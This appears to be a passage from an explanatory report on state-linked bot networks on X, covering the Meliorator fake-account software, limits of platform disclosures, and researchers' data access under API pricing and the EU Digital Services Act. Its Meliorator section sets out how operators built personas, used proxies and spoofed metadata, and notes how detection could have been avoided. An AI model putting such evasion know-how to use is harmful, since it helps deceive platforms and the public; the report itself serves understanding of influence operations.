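Governments can sometimes obtain the software used to run fake accounts. In July 2024 the FBI, the US Cyber National Mission Force and agencies in Canada and the Netherlands published an advisory about Meliorator, a program that affiliates of the Russian state broadcaster RT used to run fake accounts on X. The US Justice Department announced at the same time that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts.

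The program divided the work into steps:

1. An operator chose traits for a persona, such as its location and political views, and the software filled in the rest. The program called these identities "souls".
2. The software registered an account for the persona. The operators ran their own email servers on the two domains, which gave them as many addresses as they needed.
3. It assigned the account a proxy, an intermediary computer that made the account appear to connect from the persona's supposed location.
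4. The operator assigned automated actions, called "thoughts", such as posting, liking or reposting another persona's message.

The advisory calls Meliorator "AI-enhanced", but this does not establish that a language model wrote the posts. The case is better evidence of how an operator can fake account metadata. Meliorator could change an account's reported browser details, and it matched each network address to the persona's biography. A platform that checked only whether an account's location matched its profile would have found nothing wrong.

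Hundreds of accounts presented as unrelated people had registered with email addresses on two obscure domains. X could see the domains in its sign-up records, but the public could not. An operator could have avoided this link by using a popular email service.

The advisory describes what the software could do, but it does not measure how many people the accounts reached.

### Why company disclosures are hard to verify

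Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, outside researchers could check some of the company's findings. On 26 October, the day before the purchase, Twitter gave researchers posts from six networks that had targeted the American midterms, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. The data let DiResta's team and the Atlantic Council measure how much engagement the networks received. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes, and the most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements.

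The coordination study by Schoch and colleagues also relied on such releases. X released no comparable dataset with its August 2026 announcement, so nobody can test whether their method, or any bot classifier, would have detected the 200,000 accounts.

Companies also choose what to announce and may have a stake in the subject. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese data-centre propaganda came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building data centres. Graphika's findings are a partial exception to this. OpenAI and Musk's companies depend on data centres, and OpenAI was also a target of one of the campaigns it reported.

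A company's commercial interest does not make its evidence false. OpenAI published details that weakened any claim of a major threat, including that most of the posts it found in the Tech and Tariffs campaign received little or no engagement. Linvill searched for the data-centre posts and independently confirmed that some existed. X's figure of 200,000 accounts has not been independently confirmed. *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Twitter disclosed networks of similar size in 2019 and 2020, which makes the figure plausible.

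Platforms also sometimes fail to act on accounts that others have identified, so an account's survival is weak evidence that it is genuine. In November 2023 Meta publicly named 90 X accounts linked to Russian and Chinese operations. Stanford's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* found that X had removed only four of them by mid-February 2024. X suspended 81 more about 12 days after The Washington Post reported on the delay, and five were still active in late April.

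### What outside researchers can still see

Twitter ended free access to its API in 2023 and then charged $100 a month for 10,000 posts or $5,000 a month for a million. Larger amounts were available only by contract. At the $5,000 rate, gathering the 17.8 million tweets that Minici and colleagues collected for their study of the 2024 election would have taken 18 months and cost $90,000. Some researchers now work through authorised companies or keep their own archives, as Clemson does. An archive is especially valuable after a suspension, because the account's public record disappears from the platform.

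In November 2025, X began publicly displaying account locations, a coarse version of data that only the company had held. The display helped the Clemson team link networks to China and Iran. It also shows how often an account's username has changed. X soon withdrew a related field, the country where an account was created, because it was unreliable for older accounts.

The display works best against operators who do not disguise their location. Travel and VPNs can make an honest user look foreign, so a mismatch justifies a closer look at the account but does not prove deception.

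**The EU's Digital Services Act.** This law gives researchers two routes to data from the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU:

- Qualified researchers can ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and follower counts. They do not have to belong to a university.
- Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can request data that is not public. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

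The first route has not worked well on X. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The second route could in principle let researchers compare public metadata with sign-in or device records to measure how often a classifier is right about who controls an account. Platforms can object that a request would endanger security or trade secrets, for example because the records would reveal how they catch fake accounts.

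Both routes are for research on risks within the EU. X would be obliged to provide data for a study of Chinese accounts that posted about US electricity prices only if the study showed a connection to Europe.
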